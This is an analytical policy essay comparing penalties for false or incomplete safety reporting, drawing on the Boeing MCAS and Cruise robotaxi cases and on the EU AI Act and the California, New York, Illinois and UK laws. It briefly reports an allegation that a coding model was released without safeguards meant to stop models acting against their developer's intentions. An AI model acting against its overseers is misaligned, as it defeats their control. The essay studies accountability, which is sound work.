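The FAA had to decide whether the aircraft met the airworthiness rules and how much training pilots of older 737s would need to fly it. Different officials handled the two questions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which set the training requirements, needed to know what was new about the aircraft. Boeing badly wanted the group to require only a short computer course, because simulator sessions would cost airlines much more.

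Boeing's technical pilots told the group that MCAS worked only in steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever fly. This had been true of the original design, but in 2016 Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, such as those after take-off, and let it move the tail about four times as far. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, noticed the change in a simulator that November. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what the group believed, and two months later he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report. The FAA's report, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS and required only the computer course.

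In October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people. The training officials learned what MCAS could really do only after the first crash. The FAA did not receive Forkner's messages until October 2019, months after Boeing had given them to the Justice Department.

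#### Weak assumptions were a separate problem

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS was also badly wrong, but mostly for other reasons. The engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the many alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The engineers also let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time.

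This was poor engineering judgement, and the FAA could have questioned it. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2021 that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness officials about the change to MCAS. But the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and FAA officials did not fully understand how the system had changed.

A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given this finding to the FAA, an omission that is harder to classify. I think the finding was at least as important for safety as anything the technical pilots said about training, but the criminal case concerned only the deception of the training officials.

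#### A settlement, an acquittal and a dismissal

In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement on one charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of those killed. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, the estimated amount Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training. The 20-month grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing far more, and by January 2020 the company already put that cost at more than $18 billion. However, the FAA had grounded the aircraft because it was unsafe, not to punish deception.

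Forkner was the only person prosecuted. He stood trial in Texas in March 2022 for wire fraud, so prosecutors had to prove that he had misled the FAA as part of a scheme to cheat Boeing's airline customers out of money. His lawyers argued that engineers had withheld information about MCAS from him and that the messages described a faulty simulator. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Boeing had already formally admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA, but that admission did not bind Forkner.

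The case against Boeing itself lasted much longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it gave the court too little say over the independent monitor. In May 2025 the department switched to a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including another $243.6 million in criminal penalties, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing's compliance and safety programmes. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest, and some of the families asked a federal appeals court to revive the case.

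#### The disclosure law of 2020

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must now give the FAA "safety critical information", even for work that the FAA has delegated. This includes how any system that changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew works and how it can fail. A company that knowingly breaks the rule can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

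Under this law, a manufacturer cannot easily use the excuse that nobody asked about a system like MCAS. But the penalty still depends on what the manufacturer knew, and $1 million is only about 0.4% of the $243.6 million that Boeing saved on training.

### Cruise: the robotaxi that moved again

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

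California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, wanted to know what had happened. So did the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day and played a video of the crash, but did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV maintained that it saw only the part up to the first stop. Relying on a video and having a poor connection do not excuse Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, which also left out the dragging.

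The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise on the same day, but the fines came much later.

| Who acted | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Incomplete account of the crash | $112,500 |
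| NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | False report intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years |

These penalties total about $2.1 million. By comparison, General Motors took a charge of about $500 million in the last quarter of 2023 to restructure Cruise. Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and about 900 employees, roughly a quarter of its staff. A year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

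The false accounts did not cause all of these losses. The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, and General Motors blamed the cost of expanding in a competitive market when it gave up. But because of the false accounts, Cruise had to regain regulators' trust as well as fix its software to get its permits back. It never again carried paying passengers in California without a driver.

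### Proving intent in a large organisation

In all three cases, somebody inside the company knew the truth early enough to tell the regulator. To convict an individual, however, prosecutors have to find one person who knew the truth, knew what the company was telling the regulator and meant to mislead it. Large companies often divide work so that no one person meets all three conditions.

At Davis-Besse, several people reviewed each letter and signed a cover sheet. A signature shows approval, but the signer may have believed that a colleague had checked the details. Goyal signed one letter even though he thought it exaggerated the inspections. In the opinion that the NRC lawyers filed, the appeals court considered the case against Geisen perhaps strongest for the letter with photographs, because he had written the captions himself. In one caption, he claimed that someone had verified that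 a pile of acid was not wet, although nobody had.

At the FAA, as at Boeing, different groups had different information. An engineer who had told one FAA office about the change to MCAS could honestly have believed that the agency knew, while officials in another office still relied on the old description. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed the DMV. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the employees had tried to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

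Companies can be easier to punish than people. Under American law, a company is generally responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Companies also have strong reasons to settle. All three companies admitted that employees had made false or misleading statements, but nobody went to prison, and prosecutors charged no individual at Cruise. This outcome may be fair to employees who were confused rather than dishonest, but shareholders paid most of the penalties.

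A regulator that controls a permit can suspend it without waiting for proof of intent. The DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars 22 days after the crash, on the ground that it had received misleading safety information, without having to decide which employee was to blame. The Justice Department took more than a year to settle with Cruise, and it didn't charge anyone over Davis-Besse until more than four years after the false letters. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the need to prove intent in some criminal cases, since a company that gives false safety information can be guilty unless it shows that it took proper care.

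## What AI laws penalise in developers' safety documents

Most of the new AI laws are stricter than criminal law, which requires prosecutors to prove a lie, but more lenient than the NRC's accuracy rule, which a company can break with an honest mistake. They generally spare a developer that was both honest and careful, but they differ greatly in how much a careless or dishonest one can be fined.

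### The European Union

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models for failing to answer a request for documents or information, or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can also fine a developer that breaks the Act's other rules for such models, ignores a corrective measure or refuses officials access to the model.

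In each case, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 5% of a set of hacking tasks, but the true figure is 40%, because the model's tools kept crashing. If the logs were full of crash reports and nobody opened them, the developer was probably negligent. If the error instead came from a hidden flaw in the tasks that competent testers would have missed, the Commission could not fine the developer. The NRC's rule, Section 50.9, has no exception for errors made without intent or negligence.

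The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to developers with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing can still be fined up to that amount. The EU's turnover-based fines for medicine companies, by contrast, are low for companies with little turnover.

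Article 101 doesn't require an error to be material, so in theory the Commission could fine a developer for a trivial mistake. But it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the developer has made, for example under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer that appeals could end up paying more.

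It is less clear which documents the rule covers. The words about misleading information come directly after a reference to formal requests under Article 91, so a developer could argue that they cover only its answers to such requests. That would exclude the reports that developers who signed the code of practice promise to send the Commission's AI Office on each of their most capable models. If a report contained an error, the Commission could avoid that argument by formally requesting the same information, or by finding that the developer had broken the Act's separate rules on evaluating its model and documenting the results.

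A separate provision, Article 99(5), covers false answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The maximum fine is 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The provision doesn't require intent or negligence, but authorities consider both when they set the amount. It has applied since August 2025. Authorities will have more reason to use it once the main rules for high-risk systems apply, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

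### From a request to a fine

The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and the developer discuss doubts informally, and to use its formal powers if these discussions fail.

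The European Commission set out the formal steps in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also governs its access to models. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model and order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. To order interim measures, it needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

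An order to stop a model before proceedings begin is the closest thing in the AI laws to suspending a licence, and it could frighten a developer more than a fine. An inaccurate report would not justify such an order unless there was also an urgent danger. If a report said that a model could not help with a nerve agent and officials found that it could, the Commission would have a good case. A developer might still challenge the order in court, because Article 101 mentions fines and lets the Commission write detailed procedures for them, but doesn't mention stopping a model this early.

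If the Commission opens proceedings and still believes the developer broke the rules, it sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, while a few named outside lawyers and experts may see nearly the whole file without redactions. Three weeks is little time to repeat a large evaluation, but the Commission can set a longer deadline at the start or extend it if the developer gives good reasons.

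The reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading", which matters because a developer under investigation has the strongest reason to present its tests favourably. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it learns that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and it does not have to show that anyone lied.

The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it ends. A request for documents or for access to a model restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless the case goes to court. If a developer supplied a false test result in January 2027 and the Commission asked for the logs in December 2031, it could still fine the developer in 2036. TVA made its earliest statements about its transformers nine years before the NRC fined it, and under the Commission's rule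 they might not have been too old to punish.

### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 covers what developers tell the public as well as what they tell officials. The law's text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), forbids frontier developers to say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework. The ban applies outside official documents too, so it covers a chief executive's interview or a company blog post.

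This ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, however. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the hazards the law lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer that lied about whether its chatbot encourages eating disorders would not break this ban, though it might break consumer protection law.

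The ban exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If a safety manager honestly believes that a model can't help with a pathogen, but nobody has tested it on biology, her statement is probably unreasonable. In practice, this is close to the EU's negligence standard, except that the developer may have to prove it was careful, because courts often expect whoever claims an exemption to show that it applies.

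Courts will also have to decide what "materially" means. At North Anna, the NRC judged materiality by what a reasonable member of its own staff should consider. Reports under SB 53 have no such expert reader, since developers publish them for everyone. A judge could ask whether a missing test would matter to a biosecurity specialist, a business choosing a model or an ordinary citizen, and the answer might differ for each.

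Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too. A company with $400 million in revenue that lied about its model would break the law but couldn't be fined under it.

#### Unfinished reports and paperwork errors

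A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". Its transparency report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results. If the report omits an unfavourable result, the state could argue that it is not compliant, even if nothing in it is misleading. The exemption for reasonable good-faith statements would not protect the developer from this charge, because it applies only to the ban on false statements.

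Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers can therefore lawfully withhold the details of a dangerous test, while readers can see that something is missing.

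Legislators weakened the penalties in SB 53 while amending the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it.

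The complaint about the amount is weak. The $1 million is a maximum for serious violations, and it is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. The groups had a better point about corrections, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the NRC's leniency towards errors that a company corrects early. But an automatic 60 days to correct errors without penalty would be too lenient. A developer could publish a false report when it released a model, enjoy two months of good publicity, and correct the report once somebody complained. An exemption for errors that the developer finds and corrects itself would encourage honesty without this loophole.

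### Does the ban reward silence?

Some critics objected that penalising false statements about catastrophic risk would discourage companies from talking about it. To avoid penalties, a company's lawyers might tell its researchers to stop discussing the dangers of their own models in interviews and blog posts, and the public would learn less.

SB 53 addresses part of this objection by requiring large developers to cover catastrophic risk in their transparency reports, frameworks and summaries for the state. A developer that left it out to avoid liability would risk the same $1 million penalty for each document.

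The law doesn't require anyone to give interviews, though, and the critics are right that silence is safest when a statement is voluntary. The exemption reduces the risk. A researcher who says she sees a 10% chance of catastrophe is giving an opinion, and a court would struggle to call it false if she had thought about it sensibly. But a company might still prefer to avoid such a case, even if it expected to win.

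Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less. Their transparency reports must cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but needn't include a risk assessment, so they could lawfully say nothing about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's penalty doesn't apply to them, so the ban gives them little reason to disclose less than they already do.

The objection is strongest for the documents that large developers must write. SB 53 requires summaries but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. A cautious lawyer would prefer "We tested the model for biological risks and found them acceptable" to "the model answered 38 of 100 questions about culturing a virus", because the first is much harder to prove false. But an outside expert could check only the second. The ban will do more harm than necessary unless California also requires minimum details about each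 test, such as the number of tasks, the number of attempts and whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals.

### New York and Illinois

New York copied much of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same ban on materially false or misleading statements and the same exemption for reasonable good-faith statements. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

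A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could require the detailed test results that California's SB 53 leaves out. The law also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase that SB 53 doesn't include.

The bill sets a daily penalty for false information about a developer's ownership but not for false statements about catastrophic risk. Every large developer must file a statement that names its main owners and contact people. If it submits false information there, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that the error goes uncorrected, with no good-faith exemption. The penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk doesn't automatically grow while the statement stays on the developer's website. After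 1,000 days, a wrong list of shareholders could cost a developer as much as the maximum penalty for a first false claim about biological weapons. A daily penalty gives developers a reason to correct errors quickly, which would be more useful for the false claim about biological weapons.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar ban on false statements, again with a good-faith exception, and the same maximum penalties as in New York. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

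The main novelty in Illinois' law is the yearly independent audit, which begins in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York require nothing like it. The lead auditor must sign the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

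An auditor with access to the test records could see that a developer ran ten evaluations and reported nine, an omission that no reader of the published report would notice. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's own framework. If the framework allows the developer to disregard a run in which the model's refusals were switched off, the auditor may find no violation.

Illinois's fines also fall mainly on the developer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists penalties for a developer that makes a misleading statement or fails to obtain an audit. It doesn't mention one for an auditor who signs a false report, though such an auditor might still be sued for fraud or professional negligence. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it properly, which shows why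 independent reviewers need to face some penalty for improper approvals, particularly when the company under review pays them.

### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. Two bills became law on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* describes a March version of the bill that would have banned conflicts of interest, barred auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, and required the state's Government Operations Agency to handle misconduct reports.

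The other law concerns "independent verification organizations", which the agency will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says the agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the steps required to select and regulate them. The organizations must then report to the agency and the legislature every year. The official summary of the law mentions no fine for a developer or auditor that makes a false statement.

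Legislators removed a provision from an early version of SB 813 that would have made the accuracy of these assessments much more important. In lawsuits over injuries or property damage, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. A developer that obtained its certificate with a misleading report might then have gained protection from the people it harmed. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption. California can therefore assess whether the auditors are competent before it attaches legal benefits to their approval.

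### Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

Britain has no comparable law for frontier models, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for companies that develop or operate self-driving vehicles to give the government false or misleading information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold such information when they have a duty to provide it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but the company has a defence if it shows that it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

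Cruise would find it hard to defend its incomplete crash reports under such a law, because it would have to explain why its checks had not stopped them.

The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison, and a company can face an unlimited fine. An aggravated offence, with a maximum of 14 years, applies when the false or missing information concerned a danger that then led to death or serious injury. If a company concealed that its cars often fail to detect people lying on the road, and one of its cars killed such a person, prosecutors could charge the aggravated offence. They probably could not if the same car killed a cyclist because of an unrelated brake fault.

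This approach suits self-driving cars better than chatbots, because investigators can often establish which fault caused a crash. It would be much harder to show that a missing evaluation of a language model had contributed to a terrorist attack. The offences also depend on an authorisation system that is not yet fully running. The Act became law in May 2024, and the British government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

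### One missing evaluation

Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion publishes a model report and sends it to the AI Office. In the report, the company correctly states that the model solved 5% of a set of hacking tasks. It leaves out a second run, in which testers switched off the model's refusals and the model solved 40%.

In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion. The fine would depend heavily on why the company left out the second run. If the manager responsible knew reporting the run would delay the release, the omission was intentional. If two teams each assumed the other would report it, the company was probably negligent. If the testers found a leaked answer key in the second run and recorded why they had rejected the result, the company would have a good defence. It could still have avoided the dispute by reporting the run and explaining why the testers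 rejected it.

In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The attorney general could argue that the 5% figure was misleading on its own, because attackers would try to get round the refusals. The company would then need to show that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The state could bring a second claim, that the report was not compliant because it omitted the result of a required assessment. If the company had promised in its framework to publish such results, breaking that promise could be a third violation. The second claim fails if the run was not part of an assessment under the framework. The company writes the framework, so it has some control over which tests count.

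If the company published the same report after the New York and Illinois laws had taken full effect, each state could bring its own case. If courts accepted three violations in each state, and counted the second and third in New York and Illinois as repeat violations, the maximum would be $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two. Even on these assumptions, which are the most favourable to the states, the $17 million total is less than 2% of the European maximum.

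The EU's maximum penalty for a careless omission is hundreds of times higher than California's maximum for a deliberate lie, though such a lie could also break other laws, for instance if it misled investors.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No fine under either SB 53 or Article 101 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

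The most prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned a company's promises about its own conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring extra precautions to stop any model in that class from acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these precautions only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

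The dispute shows how hard it may be to penalise a developer for breaking rules it wrote itself. If a company interprets its own framework honestly and reasonably, its statement that it complied is exempt from the ban on false statements. The separate penalty for failing to follow the framework has no such exemption, but a judge would still have to decide what the framework required. Vague drafting therefore helps the developer in court. The state could reduce this advantage by reading ambiguous promises as an ordinary reader would, since the developer could have written them more clearly.

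Officials may also struggle to discover false reports. SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to demand the test logs behind a transparency report, though California's attorney general has general powers to investigate. The law protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover an outside tester who finds that the published report omits her worst result.

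#### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to prepare a proposal for Congress to override many of them. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite this opposition. The order could not cancel a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision.

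SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California's emergency services office can also let developers report safety incidents under a federal system instead of the state's, if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. This option covers only incident reports, so it would not remove the ban on false statements.

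Losing part of SB 53 in court could be worse for California than losing all of it. Trump's order singled out state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate their right to free speech. SB 53 provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. If a court removed the duties to publish and left the ban on false statements, large developers could avoid the penalty by saying nothing, and the objection about silence would become largely correct.

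### The laws compared

The table covers the penalties for false or missing information. The state laws also penalise other failures, such as not reporting a safety incident.

| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it | Fault and defence | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information that developers of general-purpose models supply to the Commission | European Commission | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026; generally August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
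| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Answers to national authorities and notified bodies | National authorities | No fault required, but it affects the amount | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher (the lower for smaller companies) | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; large developers' statements about following their frameworks; required documents | Attorney general | Reasonable good-faith statements are exempt; no such exemption for missing or non-compliant documents | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
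| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California, plus statements of ownership | Attorney general; a state office for statements of ownership | Same exemption as California; none for statements of ownership | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for uncorrected statements of ownership | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general | Good-faith exception for statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
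| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety information about self-driving vehicles | Criminal prosecutors | No intent required; the company can prove that it took proper care | Unlimited fine; two years in prison, or 14 in aggravated cases | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

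## Whether the penalties make submissions more accurate

A developer tempted to omit a bad test result from its report can weigh what it would gain against the possible fine and the chance of getting caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time. For a company that cares only about average profit, a penalty deters if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain.

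Suppose reporting the result would delay a model's release by a month, and the month is worth $50 million to the developer. If one such omission in ten is discovered, the sanction has to exceed $500 million to outweigh the gain from omitting the result, because 10% of $500 million is $50 million.

If one omission in ten comes to light, California's maximum fine of $1 million gives an expected fine of $100,000, or 0.2% of a $50 million gain. Even if every omission were detected and fined, the company would still be $49 million ahead. At the one-in-ten rate, a fine must reach $500 million to cancel the gain, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover exceeds that only for developers with a turnover above about $17 billion. At that rate, a 3% fine cancels a gain of 0.3% of annual turnover, which is about one day's sales.

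The figure of one in ten is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for safety reports. The closest evidence comes from accounting. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to search the books. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, uses the frauds that then emerged to estimate that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. At that rate, the sanction in the example would have to exceed $150 million. An omitted evaluation is probably harder to find than missing money, which can be checked against bank records.

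### Losses besides the fine

Companies caught misleading a regulator often lose much more than the fine. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties, but it also lost its permits and its business. An AI developer usually has no permit to lose, but customers might leave and investors might sue. If these losses came to $200 million, the developer in the example would lose $201 million, including the $1 million fine. It would still profit from the omission unless its chance of getting caught reached about 25%. The fine makes almost no difference to that threshold.

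Such losses are also poorly matched to the offence. Cruise lost its permits partly because its car had dragged a woman along the street. If a developer's omission never leads to an accident, its customers may hardly notice the omission, and some investors might be pleased to learn that the model can do more than the company reported.

The calculation is different for carelessness, because the company is deciding how much to spend on checking rather than whether to leave something out. Suppose a second team could rerun the evaluations for $2 million and cut the chance of a serious error from 5% to 1%. If one in ten errors is discovered, the rerun reduces the expected fine by 0.4% of the full fine. That covers the cost of the rerun only if the fine exceeds $500 million. With a $1 million fine, the expected fine falls by $4,000.

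In principle, a government could save money on inspectors by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. Becker saw the political appeal of this but noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh. He also cited studies of serious crimes in American states, which found that offenders usually responded more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in punishment. Those crimes included robbery and burglary, so the finding may not hold for corporations.

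### How inaccurate reports come to light

Investigators discovered Boeing's false statements because two planes crashed, and Davis-Besse's because workers found damage during a shutdown. Waiting for visible harm is a poor way to find errors in a model report, because somebody may get hurt first and the harm may be hard to trace to the error. A crashed plane leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, but if a chatbot helps someone culture a virus, investigators may never learn that he used it. Even with his chat records, they would still have to discover that the developer had run a relevant test and left it out of the report.

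Inspectors found TVA's error about its transformers by comparing what the company had written with the plant itself. The European Commission can similarly check what a developer writes against its model, but California has no inspectors to check transparency reports.

Outsiders caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Similarly, anyone with an account can test a released model, so false claims about what it refuses to do will probably be discovered quickly. Rival developers have the skill to rerun published tests and a commercial reason to embarrass a competitor. But neither rivals nor users can see a test that the developer never published. A rival may also hesitate to complain about an omission if its own reports have similar gaps.

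The employees who ran the test are the most promising source of information about claims that outsiders cannot check, because whenever a company deliberately omits something, at least one employee knows, and often several do.

### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee who reports an omission risks her job, and at an AI company she may also risk shares worth far more than her salary. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

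For decades, American law has protected nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. A worker fired for doing so can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to rehire her and pay her lost wages. The NRC can separately penalise the company. The law also protects contractors' employees, who do much of the work at a nuclear plant.

SB 53 protects fewer people. It leaves out contractors, and it may also leave out an engineer who maintains the computers and happens to see an unreported result in the logs, because assessing safety risks is not her job. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The channel can help the company correct honest mistakes, but it helps less when the managers who receive the complaint left the result out themselves.

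European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it extends to contractors and former employees. An outside tester could therefore be protected when reporting an omission to the AI Office.

Protection at best restores an employee to the position she had before reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, mentions bounties as well as protected channels. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. On a $1 million fine, those percentages would yield $100,000 to $300,000, which might not tempt an employee with valuable shares. On a €1.2 billion fine, even 10% would be €120 million. A bounty that large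 could also tempt an employee to let a small omission grow before reporting it, so a cap would be sensible.

### Lower penalties for companies that come forward

A company usually knows the most about its own omissions. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a regulator can get offenders to confess without weakening deterrence. The regulator charges those who confess no more than they would pay on average if they kept quiet.

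In the example, a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of a $500 million fine, so its expected cost is $50 million. If the regulator fines a company $50 million or slightly less for confessing, the company is no worse off than if it stayed silent. Deterrence is unchanged, because a company deciding whether to omit the result faces the same expected cost as before.

The regulator saves money because it does not have to inspect companies that confess. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have broken a rule and the regulator inspects a random 10% of those that have not confessed. It carries out ten inspections if no company confesses and eight if all 20 offenders do, and each remaining company still has a 10% chance of being inspected.

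The right discount for confessing depends on the chance of detection. It is 90% when that chance is one in ten and 50% when it is one in two. A company that confesses after inspectors have found most of the evidence should therefore get little discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too small to make confession worthwhile.

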